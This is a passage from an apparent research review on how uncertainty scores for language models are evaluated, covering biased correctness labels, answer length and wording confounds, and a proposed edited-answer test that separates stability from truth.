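Mistakes in the correctness labels can make an uncertainty score look better if they depend on the same features as the score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by the score and the correctness label systematically distorts the AUROC. Adding more test questions doesn't remove this bias. The choice of judge doesn't always matter, though. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared two judges on long texts, and the results for the uncertainty scores hardly changed even though one judge marked fewer statements as hallucinated.

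### Length, difficulty and wording

Longer answers are more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one false claim. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, the share of one autoregressive model's responses that contained hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. On those two fifths alone, a detector that flagged every long response would have an AUROC of 0.79 without checking any facts.

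A score that grows with length, as TRE does, can benefit from this. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) measured how uncertainty scores change with length in translations by the autoregressive model Llama 3.1 8B. For Czech-to-English translations, the score based on the probability of the whole sequence rose with length (regression slope 0.47). Perplexity and mean token entropy, which average over tokens, fell slightly (slopes −0.07 and −0.08). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found no consistent relation between length and the scores it tested, so researchers have to check each score separately.

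Very short answers can make a model look more accurate than it is. In Guo and Tan's tests, 95% of the claims in Dream-7B-Instruct's long-form answers were supported, a far higher share than for any other model. But the model refused or returned nothing for nearly all the prompts, and its answers contained only 23 claims, compared with 13,281 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Semantic entropy is the same for every run of a question, so its accuracy comes entirely from differences between questions. If hard questions produce both more disagreement and more errors, the score works as a measure of difficulty. That can help someone decide which answers to check, but it doesn't show that the score can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one on the same question.

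An uncertainty score can look more accurate than it is when both the score and the correctness label depend on wording. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model outputs "The capital city of Australia is Canberra". Their ROUGE-L overlap is only 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 marks the output as wrong. If the other runs phrase the answer differently, lexical similarity is low too, and the evaluation counts the correct answer as a successfully detected error.

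### A test that separates truth from stability

Researchers could start with questions from several datasets and generate 20 answers to each with different noise seeds, plus one with the model's usual settings. People would split the displayed answers into single claims and label each claim true or false. A model judge could do this for a larger set if people checked a sample. Researchers would report the AUROC separately for errors that all seeds share and for errors that vary, using the same true claims for comparison. If unanimous errors are as common as in Amador Díaz López's data, 500 questions would supply about 100.

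The comparison would pair true and false claims from the same dataset and from answers of similar length. A baseline that uses only the question, the dataset and the answer's length would show how well a claim's truth can be predicted without an uncertainty score.

Edited answers would separate wording from facts. For each answer, the researchers would write one version that changes only the wording and another that changes a single fact. These edited texts have no denoising runs of their own, but many scores can still be adapted to them:

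- For dissimilarity, the edited text replaces the displayed answer in the comparison with the other seeds or with the drafts.
- For likelihood, a masked model restores randomly masked parts of the edited text.
- For vector variance, an embedding-space model starts from the edited text's embeddings with noise added and denoises them again.

The edits have to correct errors as well as introduce them, because otherwise a score could pass the test by flagging anything that differs from the model's preferred answer. The table shows how the uncertainty score should change after each edit.

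| Answer the model gives with every seed | Edit | If the score tracks stability | If the score tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | new wording | no change | no change |
| Canberra | city changed to Sydney | rises | rises |
| Sydney | new wording | no change | no change |
| Sydney | city changed to Canberra | rises | falls |

Only correcting "Sydney" to "Canberra" distinguishes the two kinds of score. Dissimilarity to the other seeds' outputs would have to rise, because they all still contain "Sydney". Token probabilities and hidden states could in principle do better, if the model has learned the right answer but doesn't output it.
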